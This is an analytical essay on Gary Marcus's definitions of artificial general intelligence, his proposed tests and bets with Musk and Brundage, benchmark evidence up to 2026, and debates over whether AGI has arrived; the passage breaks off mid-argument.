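# Gary Marcus on artificial general intelligence: his definitions, tests and timelines

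## Who Marcus is and what he means by AGI

Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist, a professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University, and one of the most persistent critics of current artificial intelligence methods. He founded and ran Geometric Intelligence, a machine-learning company that Uber later bought. He has written six books about AI and cognitive science, including *The Algebraic Mind* and, with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, *Rebooting AI*. He usually criticizes deep learning, which trains large neural networks on many examples, but he does not want researchers to give it up. In a 2018 article, he compared it to a power screwdriver, useful but unable to replace the other tools in the box.

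Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI with the breadth of human intelligence. Narrow AI, by contrast, does one kind of thing, such as playing chess or predicting how proteins fold. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) traces the phrase to a 1997 article by Mark Gubrud on military technology. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Ben Goertzel popularised it among computer scientists from 2001. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* (Scientific American) that the term appealed to people who thought projects like the chess machine Deep Blue had made the field too narrow.

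Most of the current argument concerns large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind ChatGPT and its competitors. Developers train them on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train them further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Much of their improvement has come from scaling, which means using more data, more computing power and larger models without changing the basic design. Marcus doubts that scaling leads to AGI. How far he is right depends partly on how one defines AGI.

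### The 2022 definition

At the end of May 2022, Elon Musk said he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus replied the next day with an open letter, *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offering a bet. He thought the word "AGI" was too vague for a bet, so he repeated a definition he had just posted on Twitter. In his usage, an AGI must be "flexible and general, with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence".

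"General" refers to breadth. In the letter Marcus quotes the psychologists Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl, who hold that the mind has many parts and that seeing a colour works differently from planning a vacation. A system that recognises objects well but plans and reads badly has covered only one of those parts. "Flexible" refers to handling novelty, but the two terms overlap, since Marcus wrote in 2023 that generality is "the ability to cope with new things".

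He does not define "resourcefulness", but he comes closest in the letter's discussion of outliers, the rare cases for which there is little training data. He argues that people handle these because they have many ways of reasoning from incomplete information. His example of a failure is a Tesla that drove into a $3 million jet parked in a mostly empty airport after its owner "summoned" the car. The car presumably had few jets in its training data, but a resourceful driver would know not to hit a large object even without having seen a jet before.

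Marcus explains "reliability" most fully. He uses a pocket calculator as a comparison. People are bad at multiplying long numbers, but nobody would buy a calculator just because it was better at this than the average person. If he asks a chatbot for a biography, he expects a summary of what is known, with nothing made up. In his view, an AGI should do what people ask, refuse what it cannot do, and be able to tell the two apart.

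The definition doesn't specify how a system must work inside, or require it to have a body or make money. Morris and colleagues examined it alongside eight others and credited it with covering both breadth and quality of performance. They read "flexible" as implying that a system must be able to learn new skills. They were less satisfied with the five tasks Marcus attached to it for the bet. They thought failing some of the tasks might show that a system is not an AGI, but were unsure that passing them would show that it is.

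In a later essay, *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, Marcus dates the definition to May 2023. That must be a slip, because the letter carries an update of 7 June 2022, written a week after the original. According to the essay, Legg and Goertzel "signed off" on the definition at the time, and Peter Voss, who probably coined the term independently, was also content with the wording. The evidence for these endorsements is Marcus's own report, though he published Legg's approval within days of getting it. Approving the definition was also a fairly weak commitment, since it left Legg free to disagree about what would satisfy it.

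### Rival definitions

By 2023, Marcus and Legg disagreed about what AGI meant. Legg wrote that AGI was not far off, defining it as "better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks" of the sort people can do. Marcus accused him of moving the goalposts and compared the change to lowering a basketball rim from ten feet to seven. Under Legg's definition, a system could qualify by beating untrained people, perhaps by drawing on memorised answers, and the definition does not separately require reliability.

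Marcus has a point that Legg's wording is weaker than the sentence Legg had approved, but the wording was not new. Morris and colleagues, who include Legg, say that Legg's and Goertzel's early work described a machine able to do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. Legg seems to have gone back to that formula. The framework he helped write is also stricter than his remark, since its "competent AGI" level requires a system to match at least the median *skilled* adult on most cognitive tasks.

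OpenAI's charter instead defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Marcus sees this as a retreat from cognitive criteria and part of the "mission creep" that followed his own definition. But the charter dates from 2018, before he proposed that definition. His objection to dropping cognitive criteria is stronger, and Morris and colleagues share some of it. Artistic creativity and emotional intelligence may have no clear economic value, and law or custom may keep a system from doing a job it is capable of. Marcus is harsher about a test that Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly considered, which would define AGI as whatever earns $100 billion in profits.

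Marcus also co-authored *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), a 33-author paper whose definition is much more detailed than his own. It requires an AGI to be at least as versatile and as skilled at mental tasks as a well-educated adult. To measure this, it uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built from a century of statistical work on test results. The paper takes ten broad abilities from the theory, gives each one 10% of the total score, and adapts tests designed for people. A score of 100% signifies AGI.

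| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Everything from letters to long documents | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic up to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Novel problems, planning, other people's beliefs | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and altering text, sounds and images | 2% | 4% |
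| Long-term memory storage | Lasting learning from new experience | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent recall without invention | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and generating images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The zero scores matter more than the totals. Neither model could store anything new for the long term, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that workarounds can hide such gaps. A very long input window can temporarily substitute for memory, and web search can substitute for accurate recall. They also concede that a system might score 90% overall and still be severely impaired by having no long-term memory, so they recommend publishing the full profile of scores.

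*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) addresses the same weakness by replacing the single average with a family of averages that depend on an exponent *p*. One raises each ability's score (as a fraction of full marks) to the power *p*, averages the results, and takes the *p*-th root. With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 scores 57%. With *p* = ½ the same ten scores give about 49%. As *p* approaches zero, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is zero if any of the ten scores is zero. How far GPT-5 was from AGI therefore depends heavily on how much strength in mathematics is allowed to make up for a missing memory.

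These scores are old. In August 2026, several model generations after GPT-5, its 57% was still the latest figure on the website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the definition. Earlier that year, in *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expected newer models to do better, especially on memory, but doubted that any would reach 100%. Someone can sign the definition without sharing Marcus's pessimism. His co-author Adam Khoja gives a 50% chance of a public model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) argue that ordinary engineering will close most of the gaps and that only long-term memory needs a breakthrough.

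### Three hard cases

If engineers automated every job in the economy with a separate specialised system for each, they would seem to satisfy the charter's wording, which uses the plural "systems". Marcus raises this case himself and says the result would be impressive but not general. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for AI that makes human labour obsolete.

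Deciding what counts as AGI gets harder if somebody connects all the specialised systems to a dispatcher that picks the right one for each job. Marcus can't object merely that the combined system has parts, since he says the mind has parts too. But he can ask whether it could muddle through and learn a job that none of its parts was built for, as people do. If it could, it is hard to see why he shouldn't call it AGI.

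A product can be very profitable without being intelligent. The iPhone has earned far more than $100 billion, so it would count as AGI under the profit test, but under no other definition here. Marcus uses this example, as do Hendrycks and colleagues. It rules out profit as a definition of AGI, though two companies writing a contract may need a number that an accountant can check more than they need a theory of intelligence.

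Another case is a system that proves theorems but invents facts. GPT-5 was close to this, with full marks for mathematics and none for avoiding fabrication. Khoja and Hiscott report that it made up answers to more than 30% of the questions on a test of obscure facts, taken without internet access. Marcus's definition excludes such a system outright because it is unreliable. The ten-ability score only narrowly excludes it, since avoiding fabrication counts for 4% of the total and a system flawless in everything else would score 96%. Under Legg's wording, the verdict depends on how many exceptions "virtually all" allows, and under OpenAI's, on whether employers can afford to check the output. Marcus's insistence on reliability makes the most difference in this case, which is also the most open to change, since Khoja and Hiscott found that Anthropic's Claude models fabricated much less often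 and were approaching human rates.

### A fixed list and the unexpected

The definition Marcus wrote is in some tension with the one he co-signed. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (2026), Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus maintain that AGI has historically meant adaptability in new situations, as opposed to success on "fixed or curated task batteries". A few paragraphs later, they cite Hendrycks and colleagues in support. But Hendrycks and colleagues' list of ten abilities, with tests adapted from existing psychological batteries, looks a lot like a curated task battery.

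Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so graders can write new questions. They advise rewording questions to catch models that have trained on the test, and they consider solving a particular dataset necessary but not usually sufficient for solving the task behind it. Some of the abilities also involve novelty. On-the-spot reasoning includes a card-sorting test in which the person or machine must work out an unstated rule from feedback alone, and long-term storage involves learning new things.

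That helps, but the card-sorting ability ("adaptation") is worth only one point in a hundred. A deeper problem, which Mitchell points out in Scientific American, is that a machine's high score on a few abilities doesn't guarantee that it will do well on others. Psychologists trust such tests for people because people who do well on them tend to do well elsewhere. Todd also suspects that a machine scoring 100% would fall short of AGI, because some missing abilities are hard to benchmark.

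Marcus would be most consistent if he treated passing the battery as necessary but not sufficient for AGI, so that a system that passed would still have to show it could handle tasks that weren't on the list. Quattrociocchi and colleagues take nearly this view of benchmarks in general. The 2025 paper differs slightly, because it defines a score of 100% as AGI. It also leaves out physical skills, whereas one of Marcus's tasks for Musk was cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen.

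The ability to cope with new things is at least partly measurable, and AI systems have improved quickly on one such measure. ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into unfamiliar interactive environments with no instructions, so it has to work out the goal itself. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between steps. On 96% of the levels, it needed fewer actions than the median person. ARC Prize, which runs the test, warns against treating a perfect score as proof of AGI. Still, anyone who defines generality as coping with new things has to give this result considerable weight, even if small artificial worlds are more orderly than a kitchen or a road.

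### Is there any such thing as general intelligence?

Some of Marcus's fellow cognitive scientists think the whole discussion of AGI rests on a confusion. Pinker, the Harvard psychologist, finds the concept of general intelligence meaningless. He thinks definitions of AGI are either circular ("smarter than humans in every way", with "smarter" left unexplained) or mystical (a power to solve any problem). He defines intelligence as using information to attain a goal in an environment. A basketball strategy that is clever for a team trying to win is stupid for one trying to lose, so he concludes that there are "as many intelligences as there are goals and environments". He expects engineers to keep building better gadgets, and he thinks nobody should care whether the best driving system would also make a good babysitter.

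Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, told Scientific American that there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural". She argues that mental abilities can conflict with each other. For example, what makes young children fast, flexible learners also makes them poor long-term planners. The deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun agrees with Marcus that large language models will not lead to human-level AI, but he rejects the term "AGI" because he considers human intelligence itself specialised.

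Marcus can accept most of these premises. He cites Firestone and Scholl to show that the mind is not one thing, and concludes that AGI is a problem of enormous scope. His definition is also much more modest than the idea Pinker attacks. It requires a system to handle about as wide a range of goals and situations as a person does, about as dependably, but not to be omniscient or have a single master ability. If there are many goals and environments, one can ask how many of them a given system can handle. In 2007, Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter similarly defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments.

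Pinker would have a weaker case if he appealed to IQ research. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that psychometrics does define general intelligence, as the "g factor", a statistical measure of how far people's scores on different tests rise and fall together. Pinker accepts *g* but sets it aside, comparing it to horsepower, a meaningful number that doesn't explain how a car moves. I think what remains of his objection is the practical question of whether anyone *needs* one system that does everything. Marcus's definition doesn't address that question, and doesn't have to in order to make sense.

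### Which human?

"Comparable to human intelligence" does not specify whether the standard is a random adult, a competent professional or the best specialist alive, which are very different levels. Goertzel, quoted in Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), calls the human level "an arbitrary point" in any case. The other definitions at least specify a standard. Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult, although they add that a perfect score means mastery of everything tested, for which a college degree would not be enough. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) counts the precision of that standard as a strength but notes that the choice of tests, weights and pass mark remains discretionary.

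Marcus replies that he never meant the average person. He says ordinary untrained people could do three of the five tasks in the letter to Musk, but the other two (writing long bug-free programs and formalising mathematical proofs) require expertise. By this standard, an AGI must be able to do what most people can do and must match skilled people at skilled work. This is a reasonable reading of "comparable", and it is close to the "skilled adults" benchmark that Morris and colleagues use.

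The calculator fits his 2022 definition less well, because no human is right every time. Marcus also holds up the computer from *Star Trek* as the goal, which would set a standard above any human. Legg had complained in 2023 that some people now wanted a standard most humans would fail. Marcus can say that we rightly expect more of machines than of each other, and for a product that is surely true. But that demand comes from what customers want, and "comparable to human" no longer determines how reliable an AGI has to be. If a system made things up about as often as a careful professional does, it would meet the definition as he wrote it in 2022 but fail the one he defended in 2023.

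## The tasks and bets by which he would judge AGI

Marcus proposed tests of machine intelligence years before he wrote down a definition of AGI. In 2014, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman fooled about a third of the judges in a Turing test, a contest in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. It posed as a sarcastic 13-year-old from Odessa and dodged the questions. Marcus concluded that the Turing test rewards evasion. He wanted to replace it with a "comprehension challenge", described in his Scientific American article *The Search for a New Test of Artificial Intelligence*, in which a program would have to watch any television show or YouTube video and answer questions about it. One of his sample questions was why Walter White, in *Breaking Bad*, considered having his partner killed.

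In *Toward a Comprehension Challenge, Using Crowdsourcing as a Tool*, Paritosh and Marcus (2016) proposed a way to collect questions for testing whether a machine understands stories at least as well as an average person, including a thriller too new to have a study guide online. The questions come from a game for three people, in which a reader and a judge know the story and a guesser does not. In each round the reader or the guesser asks a question, both of them answer it, and the judge tries to tell which of the anonymous answers is the reader's. All three then see the answers, so the guesser gradually learns the plot. When the judge can do no better than chance, the players have collected enough questions and answers to substitute for reading the story, and examiners can use them to test a machine. The difficulty depends on who plays, since doctors will ask different things from second-graders.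 Choosing the players would therefore have settled in advance which humans the machine had to match, whereas Marcus's later tests leave this mostly to whoever does the scoring.

### The offers to Musk

The film test became the first of five tasks in Marcus's 2022 letter to Musk. He bet that in 2029 AI would still be unable to:

- watch a film and say accurately what is going on, including the characters' conflicts and motives
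- read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text
- work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description, or by talking to a non-expert
- convert arbitrary published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

Musk would win if AI managed at least three of the tasks. Marcus offered $100,000, the technology writer Vivek Wadhwa matched him, and other backers brought the total to $500,000 within days. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, report that Goertzel thought passing the tests would show real progress. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, offered to host the bet. Musk did not reply.

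In April 2024, Musk predicted that AI would be "smarter than any one human" by about the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet $1 million against it, and his open letter *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* announced that the investor Damion Hankejh would raise the stake to $10 million. This bet was much safer for Marcus than the first because, as he explained in *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*, he needed only one piece of intellectual work that the best people could do and AI could not. He gave eleven examples of things he said ordinary people do, from babysitting to writing legal briefs. He added three that some of the most skilled people manage at least occasionally: Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries. He said that in Musk's place he wouldn't take the bet either.

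Musk didn't take it, and 2025 ended without AI of that kind. On 31 August 2026, Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) says he again offered Musk a million-dollar bet and again got no answer. Musk's silence is weak evidence about what he believes, since a million dollars hardly matters to him. Marcus wrote his hardest tasks for the 2024 exchange, to test a claim that AI would outdo every human, which is a much stronger claim than one that AGI would arrive.

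### The bet with Miles Brundage

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who expected rapid progress and had left OpenAI that October after six years, accepted Marcus's offer of a bet on 30 December 2024. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027*, the two agreed on ten tasks, four from the 2022 letter and six from the April 2024 essay. They say that four are tasks one might expect of ordinary adults, two require expert ability, and four "push to the limits of the most proficient humans". They don't say which tasks belong to which group, but the order of the list fits this division.

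| Task | Human level | In the 2022 letter? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions | Ordinary adult | Yes, in simpler form |
| 2. Read new novels and reliably answer questions beyond the literal text | Ordinary adult | Yes |
| 3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries, up to *New York Times* standard, without obvious hallucinations | Ordinary adult | No |
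| 4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | Ordinary adult | No |
| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Expert | No |
| 6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or with a non-expert user | Expert | Yes |
| 7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human involvement | Most proficient | No |
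| 8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays, with little or no human involvement | Most proficient | No |
| 9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre discoveries, with little or no human involvement | Most proficient | No |
| 10. Convert arbitrary published proofs into a form a computer can check | Most proficient | Yes |

Brundage wins if AI can do eight of these by the end of 2027. A panel of judges acceptable to both men will decide, with broad discretion and several months if necessary. The judges will consider whether each task is technically feasible with modest resources, defined as roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. A task can therefore count even if nobody has built a system for it. Ten completely separate systems would not qualify, but developers may tailor a system somewhat to each task. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks such as cooking, partly so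 that the result would not depend on advances in robot hardware.

If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. If he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If *p* is the probability that AI manages eight tasks, Brundage's expected gain in dollars is 2,000*p* − 20,000(1 − *p*). This is zero when *p* = 10/11, so he needs to be about 91% sure of winning to break even. Each man has also pledged to donate his own stake to a charity of his choice if he wins, so the winner directs the whole $22,000. The break-even point is the same, since Brundage risks control of $20,000 for the chance to direct $22,000.

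For Marcus, the same terms are attractive if he sees more than a 9% chance that AI falls short, so he could sensibly accept them even if he thought Brundage would probably win. The bet is therefore almost no guide to Marcus's confidence, and the two men added a note warning readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds. A forecast he made days later is more informative. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus (2025) expressed "high confidence" that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of that year, and said he wouldn't be shocked if none were reliably solved. Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, graded the forecast correct.

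Brundage seems to have been serious about the odds. Taylor also records Brundage's 2025 forecast of "something pretty clearly superhuman in most respects by end of 2027". But in early January 2025, the 54 people who had answered Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. If they were right, Brundage's expected loss was about $16,000.

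For Brundage to win the bet, an AI would have to do at least eight of the ten tasks. Only six are at the ordinary or expert level, so even an AI that did all of those would need two of the four hardest, plus another for each easier task it failed. Formalising proofs could be one of the two, but the other would have to be a prize-calibre book, screenplay or discovery.

### Did he move the goalposts?

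In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the research and advisory firm Forrester accuses Marcus and other independent critics of moving the goalposts for AGI towards superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. Forrester complains that Marcus helped develop one definition of AGI, then shifted the debate to the ten tasks when Nvidia's chief executive declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived. Some readers had objected to the tasks from the start. One, commenting on the terms Marcus and Brundage published, thought the three prize-calibre tasks verged on superintelligence and told Marcus he had probably got a good deal.

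Marcus agreed to the ten tasks about ten months before he co-signed the less demanding definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, and he later returned to the higher standard. These dates don't fit the usual version of this charge, in which a critic raises the bar after a machine clears it. He was still inconsistent, because the 2025 definition uses a well-educated adult as its benchmark, and nobody expects such a person to make Nobel-calibre discoveries. Forrester's own standard, however, is very low. Its first stage of AGI requires a system to act effectively within a specific domain under close supervision, which leaves out most of what "general" usually means.

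The comparison with 2022 is less flattering to Marcus, because several changes made the test harder for AI to pass. The pass mark rose from three tasks in five to eight in ten, the deadline moved two years closer, the film task gained extra conditions, and three of the new tasks require work at the level of major prizes. Other changes made the test easier: the new list omits cooking, and the proof task became less demanding after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it. The proof task now covers only proofs that rely on theorems and definitions already in libraries of formal mathematics, or within a limited amount of further reading. To pass it, an AI must still convert 20 out of 20 such papers from different areas.

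Marcus also changed the 2022 offer in June 2024, adding that a single system must do the three tasks. He called this a clarification. The original letter supports him up to a point, since it justified the pass mark by saying that one or two tasks would not be enough to show generality. But he added the condition two years after making the offer, and it is stricter than the version he later agreed with Brundage. On balance, the Brundage bet is still clearly harder for AI than the 2022 offer. Metaculus forecasters thought so too. They favoured Marcus in the Brundage bet, while forecasters on the same site gave a 96% chance that AI would do more than two of the 2022 tasks before 2030, though the later deadline accounts for part of the difference.

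A harder test isn't necessarily unfair. Marcus and Brundage wrote, correctly, that success on eight tasks would be "strong evidence" of generality. They did not say that an AGI *must* manage eight, which hardly any human could. The list is therefore a sufficient test of AGI but not a necessary one, and an AI that scored six or seven might well be an AGI by Marcus's own 2022 definition. An AI that scored zero would be harder to call an AGI, because four of the tasks are supposed to be within reach of ordinary adults, so it matters a lot whether the score really is zero.

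### How many of the tasks AI can do

Marcus wrote on 2 September 2026 that the number of tasks solved "still looks to be approximately zero". The next day, in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he said that no AI had succeeded at any of them as far as he knew. The nearest public evidence dates from both before and after those statements. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for games, and Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes the code. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) describes the proof, and Artificial Analysis's *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes the robot tests.

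| Task | Nearest public evidence | Where it falls short of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| New video games | GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the set-up | Small turn-based worlds with fixed rules, not "almost any" video game |
| Bug-free code | Claude moved Bun, a software project of about 535,000 lines, from one programming language to another in 11 days | An expert supervised, the old program served as a specification, and "bug-free" is a stricter standard than working |
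| Formalising proofs | OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how waves focus, and had the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, the next day | One proof, and the models' own, where the bet asks for 20 out of 20 from the literature |
| Reading novels | Taylor judged that AI could "perhaps" pass by the end of 2025 | An informal judgement, with no set of new novels behind it |
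| Cooking (2022 letter only) | GPT-6.2 Astra, controlling a simulated humanoid robot, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks | A simulation with set tasks, not an arbitrary real kitchen |

The code result falls furthest short of the bet's wording. A non-expert's plain-language request gives an AI much less to work from than half a million lines of existing code, and Sumner could understand the problems that arose. The task is also loosely specified. As one reader of the bet pointed out, 10,000 lines can express vastly more in some programming languages than in others.

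ARC-AGI-3 comes much closer to the game task because it uses unfamiliar worlds and gives no instructions. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public for comparison, and in the more favourable set-up Astra needed on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than the median person who completed it. Memory seems to explain most of the gap between Astra's two scores. In the standard set-up, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning it was set to do. When OpenAI's software preserved its hidden reasoning between moves, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting. The most expensive run cost about $50,000, a small fraction of what the bet allows.

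Marcus can reply that commercial video games are much messier than this, and ARC Prize itself says that its environments are closed-ended and do not represent the complexity of the real world. He could also cite Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), which reported in July that AI struggled to learn a complex board game from experience, though that was before Astra. A judge might reasonably refuse to pass Astra on "almost any" game, but would find it harder to say that Astra had made no progress on learning a new game and solving puzzles in it.

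Marcus's "none" has become very hard to defend for proofs. In September, the AGI Society reports, OpenAI used Astra to formalise and verify a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model had found the solution. The local smoothing proof followed in October. Marcus made his statement before both results, so he was not ignoring them. Still, AI that can formalise new research of this difficulty should be able to formalise most published proofs whose background is already in the library, which is all the softened rule requires. Somebody still has to run the trial on 20 assorted papers.

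These proofs might also count toward the task of making Nobel-calibre discoveries. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, and the terms don't specify whether a mathematical result counts as a scientific discovery. The judges would also have to decide how much human involvement is too much, for example in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a mathematician at Anthropic guided in November. If they accepted one such result and AI also completed the proof task, it would have done the two hardest tasks, and the bet would depend on the six easier ones.

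The AGI Society's report, published on 10 September, compares Astra against a long list of proposed tests, from Turing's to the ten tasks. It cautions that abilities demonstrated by several systems don't all belong to Astra, which is a fair objection to adding up the rows of the table as if one system had produced them. It also notes that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some of the abilities proposed as parts of general intelligence. In Marcus's count, a task that nobody has tried scores the same as one that AI has failed. But the terms he agreed with Brundage require the judges to ask what is *feasible*, so they may well pass an AI on a task that no company has thought worth attempting. Neither Brundage nor the judges appear to have published a verdict on any of the ten tasks.

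## His replies to claims that AGI has arrived

People began announcing that AGI had arrived years before the deadline for the ten tasks. Marcus has disputed these announcements since GPT-4 came out in 2023, and his argument has changed little, though the systems have improved greatly.

### GPT-4 and the "sparks" of AGI

In March 2023, a team at Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, argued that one could reasonably view GPT-4 as an early but incomplete AGI. *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2023) took its definition of intelligence from a statement that 52 psychologists signed in 1994. The statement describes intelligence as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly and learning from experience.

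"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" tested GPT-4 on odd, newly invented tasks because the model might have seen any published benchmark during training. The researchers asked it to prove in verse that there are infinitely many primes, to explain how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, and to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for describing diagrams in code. To check that it hadn't memorised a unicorn, they altered the code, deleted the horn and asked GPT-4 to put it back, which it did. The paper's best argument was breadth, since the same model also handled programming, medicine, law and questions about what other people believe.

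"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" concedes that its approach is somewhat subjective and informal. It also reports that GPT-4 made things up, planned badly and couldn't learn from experience, an ability included in the paper's own definition of intelligence. When asked for 7 × 4 + 8 × 8, GPT-4 answered 88, then worked through the sum and got the correct answer, 92.

Marcus replied in the essay *The Sparks of AGI? Or the End of Science?*, which is also one of his columns for Communications of the ACM. He objected that OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's training data and that outsiders could not check the results.

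Marcus was right about the paper's method, because nobody could tell how new a task was to the model without seeing its training data, and Microsoft had tested an early version that the public never got. The altered unicorn only partly answers his objection, since it covers one task out of many. But results that outsiders can't reproduce may still be true, so the objection lowers confidence in the paper without showing what GPT-4 lacked. Hendrycks and colleagues later gave GPT-4 a score of 27%, with zero for on-the-spot reasoning and for long-term memory storage, which is better evidence that it was far from AGI.

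### "Already here"

That October, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, went further than Microsoft. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, an essay for the magazine Noema, list five ways in which the leading models were already general:

- **Topics:** they cover anything people have written about online.
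- **Tasks:** they answer questions, summarise, translate, explain and more, without separate training for each.
- **Modalities:** some handle images, sound and video as well as text, and some connect to robots.
- **Languages:** they converse in dozens, and translate between pairs for which they saw no example translations.
- **Instructability:** they can pick up a new task from a description or a few examples in the prompt.

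Their case rests mainly on instructability, meaning that a user can give a language model a task its designers never thought of. Engineers had to plan every task of a narrow system in advance. They compare language models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer, even though later computers far exceed it in speed and reliability. In their view, language models are already general, and what remains is to improve them.

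They admit that the models invented court cases and got simple arithmetic wrong. But they argue that people have flaws too, and that fixing every flaw would mean building a superintelligence, "a whole other project". They also claim that the models can perform competently at "pretty much any information task" that people can do, as long as the task can be posed and answered in language and performance can be measured.

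*Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023), by Marcus and Ernest Davis, gives counterexamples to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's 2023 claim that AGI had arrived. The models of 2023 couldn't reliably count, multiply five-digit numbers, work out family relationships or follow the rules of chess. They couldn't write a biography without making things up, or drive as well as an average adult. A claim about "pretty much any" task allows a few exceptions, but these were ordinary tasks, and several were easy to measure, so the paper succeeds as a reply to the 2023 claim.

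Most of the counterexamples are now weak. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics up to calculus in 2025, so multiplication no longer counts. Legal chess probably doesn't either, at least for the best models, because a system that can work out the rules of unfamiliar games, as GPT-6 Astra did on ARC-AGI-3, should be able to follow the published rules of a familiar one. Driving was never a good counterexample, because the Noema claim covered only tasks that one can pose and answer in language. The biographies are still the strongest counterexample. GPT-5 still invented answers to obscure questions in 2025, and though some newer models do so much less, they are not yet as reliable as Marcus asks.

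*Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, describes two earlier cases. Marcus published a list of easy problems that GPT-2 got wrong, and GPT-3 solved most of them. He then listed 15 that GPT-3 got wrong, and GPT-4 solved most of those. Such lists can refute claims about a current model, but given this record, they are a poor guide to what the next model can do.

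Marcus and Davis also tried to show that usefulness across many tasks isn't general intelligence. Engineers designed graphics chips for video games and later used them to train neural networks, but nobody calls the chips AGI. This comparison leaves out instructability, however, since somebody has to write a program for each new use of a chip. They also argued that if language models really were AGI, "presumably everybody would use them, for everything". That doesn't follow, because people are generally intelligent and still use calculators, since a special-purpose tool is often cheaper or more accurate.

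The remaining disagreement is about reliability. ENIAC was general-purpose no matter how often it broke down, so generality and reliability are separate properties. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig can fairly say that generality arrived before reliability, but Marcus's definition requires both.

### The exchange in Nature

In February 2026, two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist made a more careful case in the journal Nature. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the essay, by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, at length. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

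1. A system is generally intelligent if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. No sharp line marks the threshold, but there are clear cases: people are generally intelligent and pocket calculators are not.
2. We judge other people's intelligence from their behaviour, without looking inside their heads. We should judge machines the same way.
3. Current LLMs can pass a Turing test and match experts at many tasks. We credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.
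4. The usual objections to LLMs either name things that general intelligence doesn't require or name faults that people share.
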